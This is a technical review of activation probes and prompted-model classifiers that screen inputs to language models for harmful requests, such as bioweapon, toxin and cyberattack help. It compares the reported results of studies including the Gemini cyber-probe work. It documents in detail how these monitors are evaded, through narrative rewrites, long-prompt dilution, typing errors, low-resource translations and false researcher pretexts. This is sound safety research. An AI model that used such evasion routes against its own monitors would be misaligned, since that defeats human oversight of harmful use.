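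Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to surface wording. Their design exaggerates the effect, since they wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming terms while the routine ones are full of them. A filter sensitive to wording was bound to misclassify many of these tasks. The hidden toxin is still a problem for probe readings taken before generation. If the agent opens the file only after it starts work, the prompt's activations cannot represent the toxin, and the operator would have to run the probe again once the model has read the sequence.

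### When a false alarm is a correct flag

A subject detector for toxins should flag the antivenom task, but an intent detector for weapons should not, and the choice between these targets can greatly change measured performance. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts seek help with a biological weapon, 90 are harmless questions about pathogens, and 900 are about other things. A detector that flags every prompt in the first two groups and nothing else is perfect as a pathogen detector. As a detector of weapons intent, it has a false positive rate of 9% (90 of 990), and 90 of its 100 flags are wrong.

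The published scores therefore probably understate how well probes could detect these subjects. In subject detection, the harmless biology and chemistry texts that the probes found hardest would count as targets. The remaining harmless texts would be mostly everyday conversation, which the probes already separated fairly well. This is an inference, because neither Cunningham and colleagues nor He and colleagues scored their probes on subject detection.

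Lowering the threshold of one of these intent probes also won't make it a good subject probe. Training pushed down its scores for harmless science, and He and colleagues' variance penalty specifically suppresses isolated terms in harmless text, which are often the evidence a subject detector needs. An operator would have to relabel the harmless pathogen prompts as targets and retrain. With a suffix probe, it would also make sense to change the appended question from whether the text is harmful to whether it concerns a pathogen.

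Relabelling requires deciding whether a prompt that only mentions a subject counts as being about it. Someone who asks a model to correct the spelling of "brucellosis" in an email has mentioned a disease but hardly asked about it. A monitor that has to catch every mention should flag that prompt, though a keyword list may be enough for that job. A monitor for questions about pathogens should not flag it. In that case, the 448 innocent prompts include both targets and hard negatives, and someone has to sort them before measuring anything.

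## Rewording experiments: whether probes read meaning or wording

Relabelled training data help only if the probe learns to detect the subject rather than the phrasing of the training prompts. Researchers can test which it has learned by changing either the wording or the meaning of a prompt while keeping the other fixed.

Rewording experiments show that probes trained on existing collections of harmful and harmless prompts rely heavily on wording, though less than classifiers that only count words. Training on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones reduces this reliance a lot, but mainly for the kinds of harmless prompt in the training data. Typing errors and translation make harmful requests harder to detect, and how much harder depends on the probe and the language. There is hardly any direct evidence on how well probes detect paraphrased harmful requests.

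### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues found that their first-layer probes missed most unfamiliar attacks, but they mainly tested probes that read the last token at the last layer, in seven models. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

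The probes did far worse on unfamiliar attacks. Probes trained on the harmful dataset BeaverTailsEval caught 11 to 31% of the requests in HarmBench and 12 to 43% of those in AdvBench. Probes trained on another harmful dataset, ForbiddenQuestions, caught at most 8% in HarmBench and 15% in AdvBench, and one caught none in HarmBench.

Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier that here only counted words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data. Its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100% and was usually above 95%. Wording alone can therefore give high accuracy on these collections, although this doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues.

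To find out what the probes used, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites so that they no longer had the sentence form of the originals, and most of the false alarms disappeared:

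| Monitored model | Source of the prompts | Flagged, form kept | Flagged, form changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

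A probe that behaves like this would be as bad at detecting subjects as at detecting intent, because the bread and bomb examples share only the wording around the subject.

Single words also caused false positives. The XSTest prompt collection includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40 to 80% of these questions.

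In the rewriting experiment, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, so some of the rewrites are odd English. The paraphrases have a different form and probably also read more naturally, so the experiment can't separate these two differences. Still, the effect is so large that sentence form very likely accounts for much of it.

### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold

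Wang and colleagues conclude that probing for malicious prompts gives a false sense of security. This was clearly true of their own probes, but other probes might do better for several reasons.

Small training sets don't fully explain the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. The researchers took at most 500 prompts from each collection, so each probe had no more than 1,000 examples to learn from. But David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found a gap even after training probes for malicious prompts on about 168,000 examples from 29 collections. Their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar data. When they tested five probe designs on collections left out of training, AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92.

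The training data also lacked hard negatives, so a probe could fit them perfectly well by form and vocabulary alone.

The fixed threshold may also partly explain this result, as in the comparison of layers. Suppose a probe gives familiar attacks scores near 0.9, unfamiliar attacks 0.4 and harmless prompts 0.1. It misses every unfamiliar attack at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch them all without flagging any harmless prompts.

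Probes trained with hard negatives can still have both poor ranking and a misplaced threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for four models on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with harmful ones that contain the same alarming words. He then tested them on OR-Bench, which has harmless prompts that sound harmful and a separate set of toxic prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, because these got lower scores. No other threshold would have worked well either, since AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.84.

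At their default threshold, these probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The operator of a cascade could tolerate that if prompts that sound harmful are a small share of traffic.

### Two requests on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, separated ranking from thresholds more carefully. He collected pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and in a similar form. A pair might contrast deploying malware with analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The main test used 70 pairs, and three further sets brought the total to 450.

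The probes were trained on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 Alpaca instructions. Each probe's direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations, and a prompt's score was how far its activation lay along that direction. Schwarz set the thresholds to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests.

The probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 in five models on a broad test that compared AdvBench requests with harmless XSTest questions. AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the 70 pairs, where the probes still caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones.

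In 83 to 93% of pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner. But an operator needs a single threshold for all topics. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 8 in a malware pair, and 6 and 5 in a fraud pair. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the legitimate malware request. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs from the same set, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23 to 33%.

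Other simple classifiers trained on the same 200 prompts made the opposite error, catching only 20 to 67% of the harmful requests while flagging at most 21% of the legitimate ones.

Schwarz and Tsatsos both trained text-only classifiers on the same prompts as their probes. These classifiers weigh the words in a prompt, or short sequences of letters, by how often they occur and how rare they are in general:

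| Test | AUROC, probes | AUROC, text-only classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench against harmless XSTest questions (Schwarz) | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| Pairs on the same topic (Schwarz) | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.57 |
| XSTest, unfamiliar types of prompt (Tsatsos) | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 at best |
| OR-Bench (Tsatsos) | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 at best |

Counting words was almost enough on the easy test. On the harder tests, the probes had a clear advantage in most cases, so they detect something beyond vocabulary, but the advantage was only 0.03 with Llama 3.1 8B on OR-Bench. This comparison is more useful than the one with Naive Bayes because it includes prompts whose words don't reveal the answer.

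The results for pairs look much better if the aim is to detect the subject. Both requests in a pair are then targets, and the probes flagged 81 to 99% of them but at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest questions. The probes behaved roughly as subject detectors should, flagging malware regardless of what the user wanted to do with it and not flagging the Python process.

Vocabulary or sentence form may explain part of the probes' results, because the text-only classifiers showed a weaker version of the same pattern, flagging 69 to 79% of the paired requests and 1 to 5% of the XSTest questions. The probes also responded to dangerous topics in general, and Schwarz did not test whether a probe could pick out a single subject such as virology.

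### Training data that make shortcuts useless

McKenzie and colleagues got much better results on unfamiliar data than Wang and colleagues did. The McKenzie probes, which detect high-stakes conversations, had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets that differed greatly from the training data, including medical notes, mental health posts and records of tool use.

All of the training examples were synthetic. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes prompts, certain words gave away the label. They therefore built the data in stages:

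1. GPT-4o invented a wide range of high-stakes and low-stakes situations.
2. For each situation, it wrote prompts that varied in tone, length, language and style.
3. It rated each prompt's stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped prompts with middling stakes (4 to 7) or confidence below 8.
4. A classifier that only counts words identified prompts dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial", and the researchers dropped those too.

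This design addresses the problem that Wang and colleagues identified. Varied styles make sentence form a poor guide to the label, and the word filter makes vocabulary a poor guide too. The design did not remove every shortcut, though. The probe trained on these data still reacted to the word "emergency" in a question about a food delivery, and phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered its scores for serious cases.

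The test was also easier than real use in some respects. The researchers removed ambiguous prompts from the test collections too. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, though people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the training data explain the gap. McKenzie and colleagues probed for a different target and used all the tokens at layer 31 of an 80-layer model, while Wang and colleagues mainly used the last token at the last layer.

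The word filter would need changing for a subject probe, because "anthrax" is good evidence that a prompt concerns anthrax, whereas "trivial" is only an accidental cue to low stakes. Dropping every prompt with a telltale word would remove many of the clearest examples. It would be better to balance the incidental wording, for example by asking the same kinds of question about anthrax and about bread, and to add prompts that refer to the pathogen without naming it.

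Kale and Vishwanath changed only the training data, not the classifier, so their study is better evidence of how training data affect a probe. Their probes are meant to detect instructions planted in material that an agent reads. In the usual test for such probes, planted instructions tend to appear at predictable points in the conversation and make the material longer. A baseline that used only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

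Kale and Vishwanath built two kinds of harmless counterpart to the attacks. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the planted instruction. A look-alike has the same formatting as the attack but contains a harmless notice. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes across six models, in applications they had seen in training. When twins and look-alikes were added to the training data, these rates fell to 17% and 11%. The AUROC for attacks against their clean twins was 0.98, up from 0.92 for the same classifier trained on the usual data.

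Each addition to the training data mostly fixed only the shortcut it targeted. Adding only twins barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes, and adding only look-alikes left many twins flagged. The new training look-alikes all copied one attack format, and the retrained probes still flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other formats. A developer can't assume that training on one kind of hard negative will prevent false alarms on another.

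The same data improved a text-only classifier just as much. Its false alarms on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%, and it separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe did. The two detectors differed on new applications, where Kale and Vishwanath measured how many of the attacks that had fooled the agent each one caught. With a threshold chosen on the training applications, the probe caught 82% and the text-only classifier 38%. With a threshold chosen on the new application's normal traffic instead, the probe caught 74% and the text-only classifier 87%. In this case the probe's advantage was that its threshold transferred better to new applications, which is useful when an operator can't recalibrate for every new product.

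Schwarz found much the same when he trained probes on his matched pairs. They separated held-out pairs with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.995, so the activations contained the distinction that the original probes had missed. But a word-counting classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, and adding activations to the text features did not detectably improve performance. Once training data contain the right contrasts, much of the advantage of reading activations may disappear.

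### Asking a question before the probe reads

Wang and colleagues also asked three of their monitored models directly whether prompts were safe. The models correctly classified 96.5 to 100% of the prompts in two harmful and two harmless collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, where the probes had done badly. The probes failed to detect a judgement that the models could evidently make.

One remedy is to add an instruction that makes the model start forming the judgement before the probe reads its activations. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their suffix probe for biological weapons. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested which part of the instruction helps.

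The method reuses the model's stored computation. As the model processes the user's prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and uses them to pass information from that token to later ones. The operator appends an instruction of about 29 tokens, for example to classify the input as malicious or benign, and the model processes only these new tokens, using the stored lists for everything before them. The probe reads the activation at the last new token. The operator then deletes the keys and values stored for the instruction, and the model begins its answer from the end of the user's prompt, as it would have without the instruction.

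David and Fomin trained probes on all but one of 13 collections, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each of the nine collections that contain malicious prompts. These are the average changes compared with a probe that reads the end of the user's prompt. The first three columns of numbers give AUROC in hundredths, and the last three give the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate, in percentage points:

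| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B | Llama, caught | Qwen, caught | Gemma, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Asking the model to sort prompts into "A" and "B", with no explanation of either label, improved the ranking about as much as naming the real classes. At a strict threshold, though, naming the classes made a large difference for Llama and a smaller one for Gemma, so it is the better choice for a monitor that blocks users.

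The probes still caught only a modest share of unfamiliar attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, that share rose from 31% to 51% for Llama, from 18% to 42% for Gemma, and from 30% to 35% for Qwen. Results also varied widely between collections. Even without an added instruction, the Llama probe caught 78% of AdvBench, compared with 15 to 42% for Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model. Training on many collections of attacks probably helped, although some of those collections may resemble AdvBench.

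David and Fomin offer a partial explanation. In Gemma, the directions that separated malicious from benign activations were almost unrelated across collections, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding a classification instruction raised the similarity to 0.90, which would give a probe trained on some collections a better chance of working on others. This can't fully explain the gain, because Llama's directions already transferred well without an instruction, yet adding one improved its AUROC as much as Gemma's.

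It is unclear how much of this carries over to early-layer probes for sensitive subjects. The probes all used late layers, and the model may need many layers before the instruction affects how it represents the prompt. David and Fomin also tested only maliciousness. They point out that testing a target unrelated to safety, such as task type, would show whether asking for a classification helps in general or only draws on the model's safety training. A subject such as virology would work equally well.

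### Typing errors

Typing errors change the text of a request but usually not its meaning, so they directly test whether a probe depends on surface form. David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 small errors per message, like those people make when typing in a hurry. In a separate check with three models, which also included much heavier errors, a judge found that the model still understood the request the same way in 94.6% of cases.

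At a 1% false positive rate, the share of malicious prompts caught by a linear probe at the last prompt token fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, which again understates a loss that an operator would notice.

This happens mostly because the probe uses only the last token's activation. An error rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of that effect remains ten tokens later, so the probe is vulnerable to errors near the end of the message. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same token didn't help. Probes that used every token in the prompt lost at most half a percentage point.

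Pooling was less reliable in a harsher test that spread errors through the whole message. An attention probe and one based on maximum scores each lost about 4 points, the last-token probe lost 7, and a neural network that averaged over all tokens lost 17.

The researchers also tried two remedies that keep the probe at a single position. Training on prompts with errors raised detection under the lighter errors from 85.4% to 93.8%. Appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens and reading at its end raised it to 98.7%, because the added tokens separate the errors from the probe. All of these figures come from familiar collections, so they show how much typing errors reduce detection, not how well the probes would detect new attacks.

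### Translations

Translation changes nearly every token and keeps the meaning. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. They did this once with AdvBench attacks and Alpaca instructions, and once with XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble its harmful ones. These are some of the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

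| Language | AdvBench against Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Translation hardly affected the probe's performance when the negatives were easy. When they were hard, the probe still worked in languages with plenty of training text but did much worse in the others, and in Amharic it was little better than guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. In both models, the best layer for the hard test was much deeper than for the easy one, which is another reason not to choose a shallow layer based on easy data.

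Bad translations explain only part of this. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English to measure how much had been lost. The loss was about equal for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, yet AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by less than 0.04 in the other two. Languages that the model splits into many tokens per word tended to do worse, but with only nine languages the researchers couldn't establish a cause.

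The test was easier because the probes had been trained on the English originals of the translated prompts. A new request in Swahili would probably be harder to classify. The English score of 0.997 also looks high compared with the 0.88 to 0.93 that Tsatsos got when he held out whole types of XSTest prompt.

The results are fairly encouraging for subject detection. Probes separated attacks from ordinary instructions almost as well after translation, and this task is closer to recognising a sensitive subject than the task of separating two similar questions is. But it is also the test in which shortcuts help most, and nobody has run it with a single subject as the target.

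An operator can also train on translations. Verma and colleagues trained their detector on 2,800 English prompts and translations of them into about half of the languages and encodings they studied. It averaged 86% accuracy across 53 natural languages. On six multilingual collections it averaged 86.4%, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, a multilingual text classifier trained on far more data. PolyGuard did better on some of the six, including the Ukrainian one.

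### The missing test of paraphrase

None of these experiments measured how often a probe misses harmful requests that have been paraphrased without changing their meaning. Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless text. Their results show that sentence form can cause a false alarm, which makes it likely that a change of form can also cause a miss. The Gemini researchers' tests on rewritten cyber requests come closer to measuring how often that happens.

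Such a test would be simple to build for a subject probe. A developer could have a model paraphrase questions about one pathogen several times, then check that each version keeps the same meaning. Half of the versions could include the pathogen's name and half omit it. Questions of the same form about bread or bicycles would serve as hard negatives. If the probe scored the pathogen questions high in every wording and the hard negatives low, it would be responding to the subject. Running a keyword list on the same prompts would show how much of that success came from the name alone.

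## Tests under changed conditions: cyber requests to Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks when prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash differ from those used in training. One part of the study is the closest thing to a paraphrase test. All the results come from a layer halfway through the model, read before it generates a response, and the researchers did not try shallower layers.

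A probe that averaged over all tokens missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long prompt, and better pooling eliminated most of these misses. The probe the researchers selected was still vulnerable to rewording. It missed about one in twelve direct requests, but more than two in five after the requests were rewritten as narratives.

### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

Defenders and attackers do much of the same work. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark built from 430 tasks on vulnerable software, splits each task into three phases: security analysis, proof of concept, and exploit. For a flaw in the programming language PHP, the security analysis identifies a function that handles errors badly and can write outside its allotted memory. The proof of concept is an input that makes PHP crash, which confirms the flaw but gives an attacker little else. The flaw becomes a means of attack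 only with the exploit. Public code repositories often use the terms "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so the term used in a request is a poor guide to what the sender wants.

Experts also find these requests hard to classify. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts reviewed 300 candidate requests and kept 150 that they all agreed on, 50 each of benign, ambiguous and high-risk. They often disagreed because a request left out information, such as whether the sender had permission to test the target. Senders can also lie about such details. Google has observed attackers posing as security researchers, or as students in a hacking competition, to get help that Gemini would otherwise have refused.

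Security requests also share vocabulary with ordinary coding requests, which are far more common.

### Separate data for training, thresholds and testing

The training set had only 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on different data, which included ordinary chat from another Google product but no coding prompts. The ordinary short prompts in the final test were all about coding. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets.

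The test also included several kinds of text that were missing from the data used to set thresholds:

- harmless security questions chosen by experts, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017
- harmless and malicious conversations of several turns
- very long prompts full of computer code
- attacks combined with published jailbreaks
- narrative rewrites of attacks

This is a much harder test than holding out prompts from the training collections. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), for example, standard probes trained on one of two safety datasets and tested on the other had an average AUROC of only 0.78, even though the monitored model stayed the same.

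To compare detectors on a single scale, Kramár and colleagues computed a weighted error:

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on test set i and wᵢ is its weight. They give false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore costs as much as a rise of one point in misses on one of the attack sets. The reasoning is that real attacks are very rare, and that blocking an occasional security question is acceptable while blocking ordinary users is not.

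### Three ways to pool a long prompt

The probes in this study are more elaborate than a weighted sum. A small neural network first turns each token's activation into a shorter list of numbers, y_j. Several scorers, called heads, then each use their own learned weights to reduce the whole prompt to one number. The probe adds these numbers and a bias, then applies the sigmoid. The probe designs differ in how a head combines the tokens.

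An attention head computes two numbers for each token, a value v·y_j and an importance q·y_j, and takes a weighted average of the values:

A = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

The exponential gives important tokens far more weight than others. EleutherAI's *attention probes* proposes this weighting instead of averaging all tokens equally or relying on the last one.

A MultiMax head ignores importance and keeps the highest value in the prompt:

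M = max_j (v·y_j)

The maximum of rolling means combines the two. It computes the attention average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then keeps the highest result:

R = max_t [ Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j) ], with j running from t − 9 to t

Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens sits inside a codebase. Each harmful token has an importance of 6 and a value of 4, and each token of code has an importance of 0 and a value of −1. Since exp(6) is about 403, each harmful token counts as much as 403 tokens of code. This is what a single head would produce:

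| Pooling | With 150 tokens of code | With 900,000 tokens of code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.96 | −0.89 |
| MultiMax | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The attention method works very well on the short prompt. In the long prompt, the harmful tokens have a combined weight of about 20,000, compared with 900,000 for the code, so they hardly affect the average. The amount of code around the request doesn't affect the two methods that take a maximum.

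Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because any token can trigger one. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a value of 4, MultiMax would give a false peak in about 0.02% of harmless 200-token prompts but 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

Rolling means reduce this risk. A stray token with a value of 4 and an importance of 0, surrounded by nine tokens of ordinary code, gives an average of only −0.5. But if the stray token has an importance of 6, the average is 3.89 and averaging barely helps. He et al. describe the same weakness in probes for weapons requests.

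### Results on long prompts

For the long tests, Kramár and colleagues added related code repositories to short requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. In the malicious prompts, the request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
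| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe (maximum of rolling means) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% |

As the arithmetic suggested, probes that averaged scores missed nearly every attack, some that took the maximum score flagged far too much, and the rolling design avoided both failures. The published miss rates are consistent with a set of 231 attacks. If that was the size, the selected probe missed seven and Flash missed fourteen, which is too small a difference to rank them.

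The moving-average probe, which Cunningham and colleagues found useful for bioweapons prompts, caught nearly all the long attacks here as well, but its false positive rate would be unacceptable in most deployments. It also flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. Long prompts were also a problem for Flash Lite, which read the text itself and missed more than half of the attacks.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took far more compute. The rolling design achieved a similar result when trained only on short prompts.

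These linear probes were probably worse than they needed to be. In a side experiment on other datasets, linear probes trained with the same software had a median AUROC of 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with logistic regression, which is also a linear method. Kramár and colleagues suspect this is because they had tuned their training procedure for larger probes. Better training would probably help on short prompts, but a short request would still have little effect on an average over 900,000 tokens.

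Two other studies support the point about length. In *Speculative Probing*'s test for hidden personal data, a MultiMax probe was among those that classified every text correctly. However, it read the middle layer, while the pooled probe that performed badly used the last layer, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared pooling methods for detecting false statements in answers. With the model Mistral-Nemo, maximum pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

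Averaging is less harmful when the whole text is about the subject. The side experiment included three tests of whether a news article was about politics, technology or entertainment, and even the badly tuned linear probe with mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.97 on each. On four tests of ethical judgement, it scored between 0.67 and 0.81. The training and test articles came from the same collections, so the results don't show that the probes would recognise subjects in unfamiliar text. They do suggest that a subject detector can often use simple pooling for short prompts but needs another method when the sensitive part may be a small fraction of the input.

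### A search for better designs

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers examined two closely, and both used something like MultiMax. The final design used both the lowest and highest values in the prompt, and multiplied each value by a learned gate that could shrink or enlarge it.

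That probe missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the harmless long prompts, so it was about as good as the selected probe. AlphaEvolve had received feedback on some long prompts during its search, which may have helped. Across all the tests, the difference between the two designs was well within the uncertainty.

The choice of pooling affected error much more than the random starting point for training did. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the data used to set thresholds. Selecting the best version this way reduced the weighted test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. In a typical training run, the linear probe with mean pooling had an error of 6.4%, and the best design had an error of 2.5%.

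### Direct requests and narrative rewrites

On short prompts and conversations, neither the selected probe nor prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash was better throughout:

| Test set | Selected probe | Prompted Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Direct attack requests missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
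| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Narrative rewrites missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe and Flash missed the same share of direct requests, but of the 431 rewrites, the probe missed 183 and Flash missed 89. A rewrite could have accidentally removed the harmful purpose, so a judge model compared the answer to the rewrite with the answer that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if the answer to the rewrite was at least as harmful.

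This is the best evidence in the study that the probe depends partly on how people phrase requests. However, a narrative changes the apparent purpose of a request as well as its wording, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrase. A probe for cybersecurity as a subject might work better on narratives, since a story about an attack still involves that subject, but the researchers did not train one.

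The gap between the probe and Flash also depends on pooling. Kramár and colleagues trained the same rolling design but scored prompts with MultiMax, and this probe missed 22.97% of the rewrites, close to Flash's rate and lower than the 33.87% missed by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, it flagged 1.85% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.23% for the selected probe, and about twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe did. An operator who worried most about rewording might accept these extra false positives.

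Published jailbreaks gave the opposite result: the probe missed far fewer than Flash did. Some of these jailbreaks add text to the request but leave its original wording intact, so a rolling window can still detect it. The added text can dilute the mean probe's score, and that probe missed 70% of the jailbreaks. Robustness to known jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to robustness against rewording.

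The probe may do poorly on conversations simply because its training data included only 41 malicious ones. It flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash did, which fits with its being trained to detect intent.

### Which detector did better overall

In the paper's main table, Flash has a lower weighted error than the selected probe (2.04% against 2.64%). No probe in the table beats Flash or Pro, although the better probes are close to both and clearly ahead of Flash Lite. This contradicts parts of the paper's text, which describe the probes as better than all the language models.

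An earlier weighting may explain the discrepancy. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. They published both sets of results:

| Detector | Weighted error, final weights | Weighted error, earlier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
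| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% |
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18% | 1.63% |

Under the earlier weights, the selected probe had a lower weighted error than every language model, but at a stricter threshold that made it miss 17% of direct requests and 70% of the rewrites. The attention probe tied with Pro despite missing 92% of the long attacks. Because misses add so little to the weighted error under these weights, it is a weak measure of safety.

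Another problem is that the printed final weights of 50, 5 and 2 don't reproduce the published errors, which fit a weight of 2 for misses. With the printed weight of 5, Flash's error would be about 3.1% and the selected probe's about 4.2%, so Flash would lead by a wider margin.

Neither ranking fairly compares activations with text. The probes were trained on labelled examples, and the researchers could adjust the probes' threshold to suit the chosen weights. The Gemini models received only an instruction and answered yes or no. Eight alternative instructions changed the balance between false alarms and misses, but none reduced both. Kramár and colleagues did not fine-tune a text classifier on the same prompts, although such classifiers have matched or beaten probes in several other studies.

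### A cascade with two thresholds

The selected probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, which is too many for a detector that blocks users on its own. If 100 in a million prompts were direct attack requests, only about one flag in 78 would be correct.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model. The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and treats a prompt with probe score s as follows:

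- if s ≤ τ₁, it accepts the prompt as harmless
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, it asks the language model and adopts its verdict
- if s ≥ τ₂, it flags the prompt without asking

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, for instance, the language model would classify a prompt that scores 0.6, while the probe alone would classify prompts that score 0.1 or 0.98. A cascade with only the lower threshold would also send the prompt that scores 0.98 to the language model. This is better if the probe detects subject matter, because a prompt that is certainly about malware may still be harmless.

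To choose the thresholds, the researchers began with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then moved prompts to the probe, starting with those it scored highest and lowest and working inward, each time taking the step that added the least error per language model call saved. Some steps reduced the error, because the probe was right about prompts that the language model got wrong.

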